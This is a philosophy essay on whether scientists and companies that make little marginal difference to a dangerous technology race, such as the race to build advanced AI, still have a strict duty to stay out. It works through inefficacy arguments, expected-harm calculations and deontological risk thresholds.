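# Strict Duties to Abstain for Marginal Contributors to Risky Technology Races

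## The claim that abstaining would change nothing

A technology race is a contest in which whoever finishes first gains the most, so precautions that take time lower a competitor's chance of winning. Some races, such as the nuclear arms race, endanger people who have no part in them, and many researchers fear that the race to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) does too. Anyone with a chance to join such a race, whether a scientist with a job offer or a company with capital, can argue that the others will carry on regardless, so staying out would mean giving up a lot and protecting nobody. These people and companies are marginal contributors, meaning that their joining or leaving is unlikely to change whether the harm occurs. Whether they can still have a strict duty to stay out depends first on how good this argument is.

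Moral philosophers have argued for half a century about the claim that abstaining would change nothing, mostly using everyday examples such as votes, household electricity and supermarket chickens. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover set out the problem in 1975 in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", an essay that the journal *Etyka* later published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. He begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better to drop the research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover noticed that the same excuse is available to a hired killer, or to the chief torturer for the police of apartheid South Africa, because somebody will always accept those jobs. Few people take the excuse seriously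 in such cases, but anyone who judges acts by the difference they make will find it hard to fault.

### The argument in steps

Put in the mouth of a marginal contributor, the defence runs as follows.

1. The harm will occur, or fail to occur, whatever I do.
2. An act is wrong as a harm only if it makes a difference to the harm.
3. Nothing else about joining makes it wrong.
4. So I have no duty to abstain.

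People who use the argument usually leave premise 3 unsaid, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Premise 2 comes most naturally to consequentialists, who judge an act by comparing how the world goes with it and without it, but others hold it too. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, quotes Christopher Morgan-Knapp and Charles Goodman for the view that "a constraint against harming can't prohibit doing something harmless". Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, adds that a single choice of this kind doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights, which lends some support to premise 3.

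Critics disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some reject premise 1. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) thinks that individual contributions in the standard cases only appear to make no difference. A common defence of this view is that any one contribution might tip the outcome. Glover challenges the premise differently, arguing that the scientist's choice has side effects even if the weapons research goes ahead unchanged. A scientist who refuses the job lowers the standing of weapons work a little among his colleagues. He can also look for useful research that the rival applicant would be less likely to pursue, and campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that if nobody listens to the scientist, and he has a large family and hardly any other prospect of work, the side effects may on balance favour taking the job.

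Other critics reject premise 2 rather than premise 1. Derek Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Hindriks similarly holds that the norm against harm applies to anyone who can both contribute to a harm and refrain from doing so. An older version of the reply appeals to the question "what if everyone did that?", but Glover, drawing on David Lyons, finds little help in it. A fair description of the scientist's act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist *in that position* accepted, and the answer is the same as before.

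That leaves premise 3. Joining might be wrong because it makes the contributor a participant in a wrong, because it is unfair to those who hold back, or because of what it expresses. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) calls such replies non-instrumental because they don't depend on any influence over the outcome, and she doubts that they are enough on their own.

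One can also accept the conclusion. In the blog post *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell imagines that everyone else is determined to bring about the harm and certain to succeed. Refusing to join in would then be a gesture they would ignore, and Chappell thinks a moral theory should permit laxity in that case because the fault lies with the others. This is a respectable answer for the case he describes, but real contributors are seldom so certain about what other people will do.

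### What a strict duty would ask

A strict duty applies on every occasion, and ordinary benefits do not outweigh it, though an extreme emergency might. If Glover's scientist has a strict duty not to develop chemical weapons, he must turn down every such job he is offered, even if it pays better or might let him do some good on the side. Under an absolute prohibition, he would have to refuse even if the work were the only way to save a city from attack. If he has only a pro tanto reason against the work, which other reasons can outweigh, he may accept the job for the salary if he has enough dependants. An imperfect duty, like the duty to help the needy, would leave him some choice about when and how far to act on it, so he could perhaps refuse this job and take the next.

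Glover is sceptical of absolute prohibitions in this area. The list would have to run from "never take part in chemical weapons research" to "never forget to vote", and nobody has said what qualifies a rule for inclusion. Strict duties avoid the worst problems with absolute rules because they allow an exception for emergencies. But a defender of the strict duty still has to answer Glover's question by explaining why ordinary benefits can't justify joining a dangerous race.

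Refuting the marginal contributor's argument does not settle that. Hindriks rejects the argument and still ends up with only a pro tanto obligation to contribute to a good outcome. On his account the obligation holds when three conditions are met:

- the act raises the probability of the outcome by enough
- the outcome is likely enough overall
- the agent has adequate reason to believe both of these things, and to know what is at stake and what the act would cost

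How much is "enough" depends on the stakes and on how much one would have to give up. People who have searched a shopping mall for an hour without success are permitted to stop looking for a lost teddy bear but not for a lost child, even if the chance of success is the same. If that is right, a contributor to a race with catastrophic stakes can't dismiss a small chance of helping as readily as a motorist might. Other considerations can still outweigh the duty.

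A duty to abstain is also narrower than a duty to prevent harm by others. Many non-consequentialists accept the doctrine of doing and allowing. As a University of Oxford reading list summarises it, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, even when refraining means that others do more harm overall. In Bernard Williams's standard test case, a traveller comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives and hears that if he shoots one himself, the rest will go free. A duty to prevent killing counts in favour of shooting, while a duty to abstain from killing counts against it. Glover sides with shooting and doubts that the distinction between acts and omissions matters that much. Someone who accepts the distinction can answer "someone else will do it" by saying that the other person is responsible for the harm they do.

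A duty to prevent harm depends on what other people will do in a way that a duty to abstain need not. Hindriks describes three hikers who meet a fourth, severely dehydrated, who will survive only if all three hand over their remaining water. One refuses and cannot be persuaded. Hindriks concludes that the other two may keep their water, since giving it up would be futile, but that they should try to persuade the refuser if he were open to it. He would apply the same test to abstaining, because he counts avoiding a harm among the outcomes to which people contribute. Much of the dispute is over whether staying out of a race is one more contribution to prevention, which is futile if the rest refuse, or a duty owed to the people at risk, which holds whatever the rest do.

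### Four ways to make no difference

People who say "I make no difference" are sometimes mistaking a small difference for none. A donor to famine relief who saves one life has made a difference, even though the famine continues. Even without that mistake, the claim can describe four quite different situations.

The first is that of the voter, who has a small chance of being decisive. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. Most votes therefore don't change who wins, but a voter rarely knows in advance that hers won't. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, compares this to firing a gun at someone when only one of several chambers holds a bullet. The shot will probably do no harm, but the chance that it will is reason enough not to fire. The relevant measure is expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome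 multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

Kagan's factory owner certainly adds some pollution, but very little. His chimney is so tall that the wind scatters its poison across the country, and no one ever breathes in more than a single molecule from his plant, which is too little to affect anyone's health. Thousands of other factories do the same, and many people fall ill as a result. The voter can say that one vote probably changes nothing, whereas the owner can say only that the change he makes is too small for anyone to suffer from it.

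In an overdetermined harm, the contributions can be large, but there are more of them than it takes to cause the harm. Glover borrows from Lyons a story about eight men who push a car uphill when six would be enough. In a harmful version, eight people push an occupied car over a cliff when any six could have done it. Each pushes hard, but none of them could have saved the passenger by letting go.

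The weapons scientist's situation is one of replacement, which Venkatesh calls pre-emption. In Williams's version, which Venkatesh uses, a chemist named George knows that another chemist will take the job if he declines. The job matters a great deal to the outcome, but it is no more likely to be filled if George takes it, so his taking it makes no expected difference. The spare people at the cliff are already pushing, whereas George's replacement does nothing as long as George has the job. Venkatesh finds the same structure in Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treats its workers better loses its orders to a harsher rival.

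Treating these as the same has caused confusion. In the debate over personal carbon emissions, Venkatesh says, two writers who argued from replacement described it as overdetermination and did not clearly separate it from tiny impacts. He thinks this led the philosopher John Broome to dismiss them too quickly. Broome puts the expected harm of a drive in a large car at about one dollar. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, however, a household that cuts its emissions frees permits for firms to buy, which cancels part of the saving, so the true figure is lower. Arguing that tiny harms are real harms does not answer this point. A marginal contributor therefore has to say which situation they mean, because each requires different evidence. A claim about a small chance needs an estimate of the probability, and a claim about replacement needs a replacement who is able and willing to do the work.

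### Glover's bandits

Glover's best-known example applies the argument to tiny increments. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred unarmed villagers at lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal at gunpoint. Each bandit has plainly harmed someone. A week later they return with moral qualms, which one of them argues away. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and no one can tell the difference that one bean makes to the pleasure of a meal. This time each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. In the English text, excerpted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), they leave "pleased to have done no harm". Yet each bandit has eaten 100 beans and each villager has lost 100, as in the first raid.

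The bandits' reasoning must be wrong somewhere, and Glover thinks their mistake is to treat a small harm as no harm. He proposes a principle of divisibility. Where harm comes in degrees, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm, so if a hundred acts like mine make a noticeable difference, I have caused a hundredth of it. Kagan objects that dividing the total harm by the number of contributors gives each a share but doesn't show what would have happened if one of them had abstained, which was the original question. Another possible reply, which Kagan lists, is that a loss can be real without being perceptible, in which case Premise 1 is false.

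The example proves less than it seems to, because these bandits carry guns, tie people up and follow a joint plan, and a reader who condemns the second raid may be reacting to that rather than to the loss of the beans. Kagan's factories are a fairer test, and readers are probably less confident in their verdict on them. Glover also limits the principle according to what others do. If I were the only person in the country to run a heater during a power shortage, my use would not combine with anyone else's to cause a noticeable loss, and he is inclined to say that I would do no harm.

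The principle of divisibility also doesn't answer the argument from replacement. Suppose a hundred-and-first bandit waits outside the village, ready to replace any bandit who leaves. A bandit who goes home then doesn't save any villager even one bean. Glover doesn't apply the principle to such cases. For the scientist with a ready substitute, he appeals instead to side effects, which may or may not be enough.

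### How a technology race differs from pollution

Most of these examples come from pollution or consumption, where thousands of people each do a little and nobody is trying to finish first. A technology race has few contributors, a prize for the first, and in the worst case harm to everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) as acting mainly to speed up one's own development and get there before others. Such a race has a clear goal state, which growth in gross domestic product lacks, and the prize is a decisive strategic advantage over rivals. The field is small enough for *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to model it as a game between a few great powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit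 risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind. The danger extends beyond the competitors and their customers. Émile Torres notes that many leading figures in the race admit that human extinction is possible. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that developers have asked almost none of the eight billion people at risk for permission.

These features give reasons both for and against premise 1. A polluter who stops at least doesn't lose the market to a dirtier rival merely by being slower, whereas a company that pauses alone, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. On the other hand, competitors in a small field watch one another, and each one's presence is part of the others' reason to hurry. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates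 this with a fictional company that builds emulations of human brains and justifies mistreating them by saying that rivals would otherwise get ahead. If every developer reasons this way, they add to the competition they use as an excuse, and the excuse would weaken if they all disregarded this reasoning. The paper concedes that this may not settle the matter, but adds that a front runner has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race.

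The circularity also matters for Chappell's concession. He excuses a person who faces others already determined to cause harm, but he objects to a theory on which each person acts rightly and together they bring about the disaster. A race in which every competitor joins because the others will is much closer to the second situation.

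## Small chances of being decisive and expected harm

Several philosophers think that most collective harms are like an election, in which one more vote probably makes no difference but might decide the outcome. If they are right, a marginal contributor cannot rely on premise 1, the claim that the harm will occur or fail to occur whatever he does.

### Chickens by the crate

Peter Singer gave a version of the argument in 1980 and Alastair Norcross another in 2004, and Budolfson quotes both at length. Singer imagines that for every 10,000 vegetarians there is one fewer chicken unit of 20,000 birds. Almost all of those vegetarians save nothing, but the one who takes demand below the threshold saves the whole unit. Singer says that for a utilitarian, the certainty of saving ten chickens ranks equally with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000.

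Kagan applies the argument to buying chicken. A butcher receives chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. Whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23 makes no difference to his orders, but after the 25th sale he orders 25 more birds from the farm. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering that order, so the expected harm of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The expected harm would be the same if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale.

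If the butcher orders a crate of T birds after every T sales, the customer has a 1 in T chance of causing T deaths, so the expected harm is one death. She can know this without knowing T, as long as the butcher keeps his orders roughly in line with his sales.

Kagan also gives a general formula. Suppose that n people act, that one of the n acts triggers a total harm B, and that the acts together produce a total benefit g, spread evenly among them. Each person's act yields a certain benefit of g/n and carries a 1/n chance of causing B. Counting the harm as a loss, the expected value of acting is

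g/n − B/n = (g − B)/n

This is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit. Adding participants brings it closer to zero but can't make it positive.

Kagan then corrects a simplification. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by not buying. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have prevented an order. Even if the 50th customer had not bought a chicken, the next person in line would have made the 50th purchase. A customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A customer who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of that at 1 in 25, so the expected harm is again one chicken.

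Some harms seem to grow gradually, with no threshold at which one more contribution makes a difference. Kagan considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to feel, and argues that no such machine is possible. If the victim is asked after each switch whether he is in pain, he says "no" when all the switches are off and "yes" when all of them are on, so some single switch must change his answer, and that switch is a threshold. Nefsky has disputed this part of Kagan's case. The dispute matters for pollution, but less for a technology race, where the harm people fear most is a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't.

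### Buffers

The threshold argument depends on the assumption that the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all such acts. If 25 purchases lead to 25 deaths, the average is one death per purchase, and Kagan infers that the expected effect of each purchase is also one death. Budolfson denies that this follows. Even if there is a threshold somewhere among n acts, each act may not have a 1/n chance of reaching it, because people often know something about where it is.

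His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. Crossing that threshold would therefore add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, the buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of bringing the month's total to exactly 18,001. Given Richard's sales record, the real chance is far smaller, so the expected effect is close to zero.

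Budolfson thinks that real supply chains are more like Richard's basement than Kagan's counter. Shops and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever the price of beef. Each link has some slack that can absorb a small change in demand. He thinks even small buffers, if they are reliably there, make the chance that one purchase affects the farm almost infinitesimal, like the chance of casting the decisive vote when one candidate has a known lead. He says the chance of being decisive generally depends somewhat on how many others are acting, but much more on how far the current total is from the threshold.

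Kagan accepts the principle behind this. He imagines a customer who has proof that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day. Her purchase would be the 67th, so its expected harm is zero. Kagan agrees that a consequentialist can't then object to it on the chickens' behalf, though it might still encourage other people to eat chicken. He and Budolfson disagree about how often real customers know anything like this.

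### How much a contributor would have to know

Chappell thinks buffers seldom justify confidence that one person's purchases will make no difference. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he points out that they do so only if total consumption is stable or otherwise easy to predict. Campaigns against factory farming make consumption less predictable. Anyone thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons has grounds to suspect that others are too, and can't be sure how many will act.

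Chappell also compares the number of people it would take to break through a buffer with the number who would change their behaviour if morality required it. If too few would change, they couldn't achieve anything even by acting together, so a theory that excuses each of them doesn't prevent any outcome they could have brought about. If enough would change, nobody can be so certain that the buffer will hold. This is a good defence of consequentialism against the charge that it defeats itself, but it's less help to someone looking for a reason to abstain, because Chappell agrees that there is no such reason when too few people would change.

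*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) gives the most detailed reply to Budolfson. It starts with large changes in demand, using an economic estimate that a million extra chicken purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 extra chickens. The increase is smaller than a million because extra demand raises the price, which puts off some other buyers. If the purchases are added one at a time, their expected effects must sum to 760,000, so they average 0.76 chickens each. One purchase could still have a far smaller expected effect if others had far larger ones, but this would be strange. A million extra chickens in a week is fewer than three per American supermarket, and a few extra sales in distant towns shouldn't greatly change the effect of a purchase here.

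Their second argument works even if production responds to demand in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches. A shopper has no effect on a flat stretch and a huge effect at the edge of a jump. But she doesn't know what total consumption will be this year, so she has to average her effect over the possible totals. If her uncertainty is wide compared with the gaps between jumps, that average comes close to the large-scale figure.

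Isaacs and his co-authors prove that the expected effect of one purchase is at least the average effect of N purchases, minus b × t. The term t measures how tightly the shopper's probabilities cluster within a range of N chickens, and b is a cap on the expected effect per chicken when people buy N more. They take N to be a million and b to be 2. For a shopper who expects Americans to eat about 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million, t is 0.04. With an average effect of 0.76 chickens per purchase, the bound is 0.76 − 2 × 0.04, or 0.68 chickens. They warn against taking the number literally, but it would have to be wrong by orders of magnitude for the small chance of making a difference to excuse the purchase.

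Isaacs and colleagues also deny that waste by itself reduces a purchase's expected effect. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell throws away more meat than one that orders exactly what it expects to sell, but its orders rise and fall with sales in the same way. Appealing to messages lost between the shop and the farm doesn't help either. If nine in ten were lost, a million purchases would also lose nine-tenths of their expected effect, which doesn't fit the production data.

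According to one argument, buying one fewer chicken can make a difference to a farm because competition keeps some farms on the edge of closing. The slightly lower price can occasionally shut a farm a day sooner, which can spare 40,000 birds a day of suffering. Most purchases have no such effect, which may be why the chance feels like zero.

Neither argument applies to Richard's customers, because they know his sales well enough to see that the threshold is out of reach. Isaacs and colleagues discuss Andrew Chignell's similar case of a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens every month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, as it has for ten years. Even there, they calculate an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens for each chicken's worth of sandwiches. The figure would fall below 0.001 only if a customer were more than 99% confident that sales will stay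 well inside the limits.

Budolfson is therefore right that the expected effect needn't equal the average, and that a contributor who knows the threshold is far away has almost no reason of this kind to abstain. The threshold argument holds, at least approximately, when large numbers of contributions make a difference and a contributor can't tell where the total stands. Chicken buyers seem to be in that position. A marginal contributor who appeals to a buffer needs evidence of where it lies as well as evidence that it exists.

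### Nefsky's dilemma

Getting the probability right may not be enough either. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky argues that an appeal to expected utility (an act's expected benefits minus its expected harms) will be too weak or too strong.

The argument from expected harm may be too weak because the chance of being decisive is so small. Suppose someone's drive pushes global emissions across a threshold that brings worse floods. Because everyone else is still emitting, the world would have crossed it a tiny fraction of a second later without the drive. John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even such a short delay might change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the delay is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. She does find one case in which a drive could do harm, which is if global emissions peak exactly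 at a threshold that the world would not have reached without the drive. But that is so improbable that the pleasure of the drive may well outweigh the expected harm.

Suppose instead that the expected harm is large enough to make the drive wrong. Nefsky describes a Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, takes frequent weekend trips and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, does without air conditioning, and now and then drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods for a hike. One of Green's drives could produce the same emissions and the same amount of pleasure as one of Lavish's. The two drives would then have equal expected utility, so if Lavish's is wrong, Green's is too. Nefsky finds this implausible. She isn't satisfied with the reply that Green does wrong less often, because Green doesn't seem to be doing wrong at all.

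She thinks the problem comes from the idea that each such act is pro tanto wrong, so that every drive needs its own justification. She would prefer an imperfect obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time, which Lavish breaks and Green keeps. This wouldn't help a defender of a strict duty much, because if the duty to stay out of dangerous races worked the same way, a company could join one race as long as it didn't make a habit of it.

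But Nefsky acknowledges two limits to her argument that matter here. She says that if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm, forbidding driving for pleasure would not be too demanding. She also allows that when people get only one chance to contribute, an obligation can be perfect, and so bind on that single occasion. Her example is voting in a particular election, where someone who must do a fair share towards electing the better candidate can't make up for staying at home by voting twice next time.

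A company deciding whether to enter a race is closer to both of these exceptions than to Green. It makes the decision once or a few times, and in a small field its chance of being decisive may be far from tiny. Firms already in the race are a harder case because they make many smaller choices, such as whether to hire one more engineer, and each may matter as little as a drive to the woods. Even so, the combined effect of those choices matters, and for a leading developer it is much larger than for Green.

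### Parfit's nuclear engineer

Some people accept the arithmetic but think that a sensible person ignores chances as small as these. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, replied to two essays that had advised utilitarians to do so. He took an estimate that an American voter has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice the average benefit that his election would bring to each of them. Voting was therefore worthwhile if that average benefit came to more than half the cost of casting the vote. (Parfit noted that the estimate was difficult because some patterns of votes are likelier than others, a caution that Budolfson's objection later turned into a general problem.)

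Parfit's better-known example is a nuclear engineer. Parfit granted that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but pointed out that most of us don't think it irrational for an engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million people. The expected harm rises from a millionth of a death to one death, but a rule that ignored every probability below some cut-off would treat the two cases alike.

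The opposite policy, never ignoring a small probability, also faces objections. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory "reckless" if it holds that a minute chance of something good enough always beats a certain benefit. Parfit's example doesn't depend on going that far, since a one-in-a-million chance is small but familiar from ordinary safety engineering.

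Parfit's example leaves out competitors who might cause the same catastrophe. If the engineer is careless and his reactor explodes, presumably no other engineer was about to blow it up. A marginal contributor to a race does have such competitors, so although Parfit gives him good reason to take a small probability seriously, he still has to work out how much of the danger would remain if he stayed out.

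### Three developers

That calculation is easy in a toy model that a commenter proposed in an online discussion of risk from AI developers. In the model, each developer in a race has an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. The developers are equally likely to be first. If the first system is safe, it prevents any dangerous system from arising later; otherwise, everyone dies.

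At least one of n developers will succeed unless all fail, so the total risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ). A developer's marginal risk is the total risk with it minus the total risk without it. Multiplying that difference by eight billion lives gives the expected deaths the developer adds.

| Developers in the race | Total risk | Added by the last to join | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 5.76 billion |
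| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.15 billion |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 230 million |

The third developer makes a difference only if both of the others fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. It must then succeed (80%) with an unsafe system (90%), which lowers the probability to 2.88%. A developer in this position can truthfully say that the catastrophe would very probably happen without it and that its entry has less than a 3% chance of making a difference, but the expected harm from its entry is still about 230 million deaths.

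The 80% and the 10% are assumptions that nobody has measured, so the result does not estimate any actual risk. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because developers use similar technology. If the system is feasible either for all of them or for none, the third developer adds less than 2.88 points, and it adds nothing if they all succeed or fail together. The model also leaves out any effect on how fast the others work, so an entrant that made its rivals hurry could add more.

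With those warnings, the model helps to show what is right in Budolfson's objection. A total risk of 89.28% divided evenly among three developers is 29.76 points each. The third developer's marginal risk is less than a tenth of that, so a developer who used the average to estimate its own marginal risk would be badly wrong. (The three developers' marginal risks, each calculated as if that developer joined last, add up to only 8.64 points because of overdetermination.) But a marginal risk far below the average can still mean large expected harm. Even a tenth developer, which would be decisive only if nine others failed, adds about 2,900 expected deaths.

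### Why the reason can be outweighed

If these figures were even roughly correct, a developer who joined for the money could not defend the choice in terms of expected harm, because no ordinary profit is worth 230 million expected deaths. The reason to abstain would then meet half of the definition of a strict duty, since ordinary benefits wouldn't outweigh it. The other half, which requires the duty to bind on every occasion, is harder to meet.

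One sign of this is that the reason can weaken when others behave more dangerously. If each developer's chance of success in the model rises from 80% to 99%, the expected deaths added by the third fall from 230 million to about 710,000, although the race as a whole has become more dangerous. If the other two were certain to succeed, the third would add none. Budolfson describes a similar case in farming, where producers could raise and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase could affect the number. On a utilitarian view, their worse behaviour would make it unobjectionable to buy from them. A strict duty to stay out of a dangerous race could hardly lapse because the other competitors had become more likely to cause the disaster.

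The expected utility approach also weighs expected harm against every benefit. In Kagan's formula, g counts in favour of acting just as B counts against it, and g can consist of many small pleasures. Nefsky uses this against the approach in a variant of the torture case. A thousand torturers each add a barely noticeable amount of pain to one victim's suffering and each get a pleasant back massage in return, so on that approach each seems to act acceptably. Chappell replies that the verdict depends on such details as how long the pain lasts, and that someone who gives priority to the worst off may reject the trade even if the pleasures are greater in total. This is a fair defence of consequentialism, but it still counts the massages in favour of torturing, which most people who believe in a strict duty not to torture would refuse to do.

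Kagan writes that consequentialism "condemns" acts with negative expected utility, in the sense that they should not be done, but he explicitly stops short of saying that it prohibits them. One reason for caution is that most such acts turn out to do no harm. Of every 25 customers at the butcher's counter, 24 buy a chicken without affecting any bird.

The clearest difficulty for a strict duty is that the same calculation can require a developer to join. If the first two developers still have a 10% chance each of making a system safe, but the third has a 20% chance, the third's entry lowers the total risk slightly, from 86.4% to just under 86%. This saves about 34 million lives in expectation. The third developer will be first about a third of the time, and in those cases it often displaces a rival that is more likely to kill everyone. Its entry lowers the total risk as long as its chance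 of making a system safe is above about 19%. A company that believed itself a little more careful than its competitors could therefore treat the expected-harm argument as a reason to enter the race, despite a one-in-four chance that it would kill everyone. An argument that the company has a strict duty to abstain would have to be based on the risk it imposes on other people, even if its entry lowers the total risk.

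## When a risk of harm breaches a strict duty

The duty not to kill is among the strictest, but almost everything people do carries some risk of killing. A driver might hit a cyclist. Häggström thinks that crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a few wrong turns in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. The duty would hardly ever apply if it covered only acts that were certain to kill, but people could do almost nothing if it covered every act that might. A marginal contributor to a dangerous race doesn't know that joining will kill anyone, so whether he has a strict duty to stay out depends on which risks the duty not to kill covers.

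### Four ways to extend the duty

Philosophers have given four main accounts of when a risk of harm breaches a strict duty, and a case from Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) shows how they differ. A man could take a truckload of wheat to the next town by road, which takes days, or cut across farmland and arrive very quickly. Local children often run through the fields, and he wouldn't see them from his high cab. The danger is greater in July, when the children are on holiday. During the September harvest, a strict rule keeps them out, and he can be very confident, though not certain, that he won't hit anyone. Tenenbaum thinks the man mustn't cross in July, even to take food to a famine, but should cross in September for that purpose.

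Forbidding any risk gives the wrong answer in September, because famine victims would go hungry to protect children who are almost certainly somewhere else. It would also forbid the man to drive on the road, since he might hit somebody there too. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that whatever a person does, there is some chance that it breaks a promise she has forgotten. An absolute duty to keep promises, if it also forbade any risk of breaking one, would forbid everything she could do.

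A threshold does better. Suppose the duty forbids any risk of death above one in ten thousand and lets other considerations decide below that level. If the risk is above that level in July and below it in September, the man may cross only in September, and only for a good enough reason. But it is hard to explain why the threshold should be one in ten thousand rather than some other number. Before defending thresholds in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) asks how an act could be strictly prohibited at a probability of 28% and not wrong at all at 27%.

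Huemer would avoid the sharp line by weighting the duty. If the certainty of killing gives a reason of weight W against an act, a probability p of killing gives a reason of weight p × W. In September that product is small and the famine outweighs it. In July it is larger but still finite, and on Huemer's view a large enough quantity of any kind of good can outweigh a finite reason. Slightly cheaper bread for enough households would then justify driving among the children, so the duty is no longer strict. Making W infinite would bring back the rule against any risk at all because, as Martin Smith notes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite.

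The fourth approach asks whether the man could justify the risk to each person he exposes to it. In July he could tell a child's parents only that he wanted to sell his wheat sooner. In September, with food on board, he could tell them that the danger was tiny and that other people would otherwise have starved. Cheaper bread doesn't justify the risk, however many households enjoy it, because no single household would lose anything comparable to a child's life by going without it. This approach keeps the duty strict, whereas weighting does not. Its implications are less clear when a risk is tiny for each person but somebody will almost certainly die.

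### Two skiers

The best-known objection to thresholds comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, which Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) summarise in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot him. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he is innocent but not if he is an attacker. (Huemer observes that many absolutists would disagree.)

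Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the evidence leaves a 4% chance that the skier is innocent, so the rescuer may shoot. Now add a second skier on another slope, who threatens ten other people and also has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting only the second skier would also be permissible. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is above the threshold, so the rescuer may shoot either skier but not both.

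This is odd because the two shootings are unrelated. Some permissible acts do become wrong in combination. Huemer imagines a bomb disposal expert who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off by cutting both. So whether she may cut one wire depends on whether she has cut the other. Huemer's principle is that if someone may do A whether or not she does B, and may do B whether or not she does A, then she may do both. The threshold seems to violate this principle.

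A defender of thresholds could reply that the second shooting is wrong once the rescuer has carried out the first, because the limit applies to the combined risk of everything a person does. Huemer thinks this reply fails for large numbers of acts. Suppose the limit on punishing the innocent is 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%. Over millions of trials they will still almost certainly punish some innocent people, so the limit would rule out nearly any system of criminal justice in a large society. It is also unclear whose acts should count. If a juror must include the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If she counts only her own, two people on the same jury may need different standards because one of them has served before.

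Aboodi and his co-authors instead base the duty on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object if the chance that *he* is innocent is too high. No one can object on behalf of "one or other of the two", so the risks don't add up across people. The same reasoning would allow criminal trials. But on its own, it has terrible consequences. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer choose at random which of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, to destroy. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. Tenenbaum makes the same point with a virus that will escape if someone drives to buy running shoes. It will almost certainly kill one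 person, but nobody can tell who. The driver should surely stay at home, even though each of seven billion people faces a negligible risk.

The reply has another gap, which Huemer treats as less troubling because it seldom arises. Risks to the same person still add up, so someone can be permitted to impose either of two risks on her but not both. This gap does arise in AI development. If a new model could cause human extinction, it endangers the same eight billion people as the last one did. A developer therefore can't use this reply to Jackson and Smith to justify considering each release separately.

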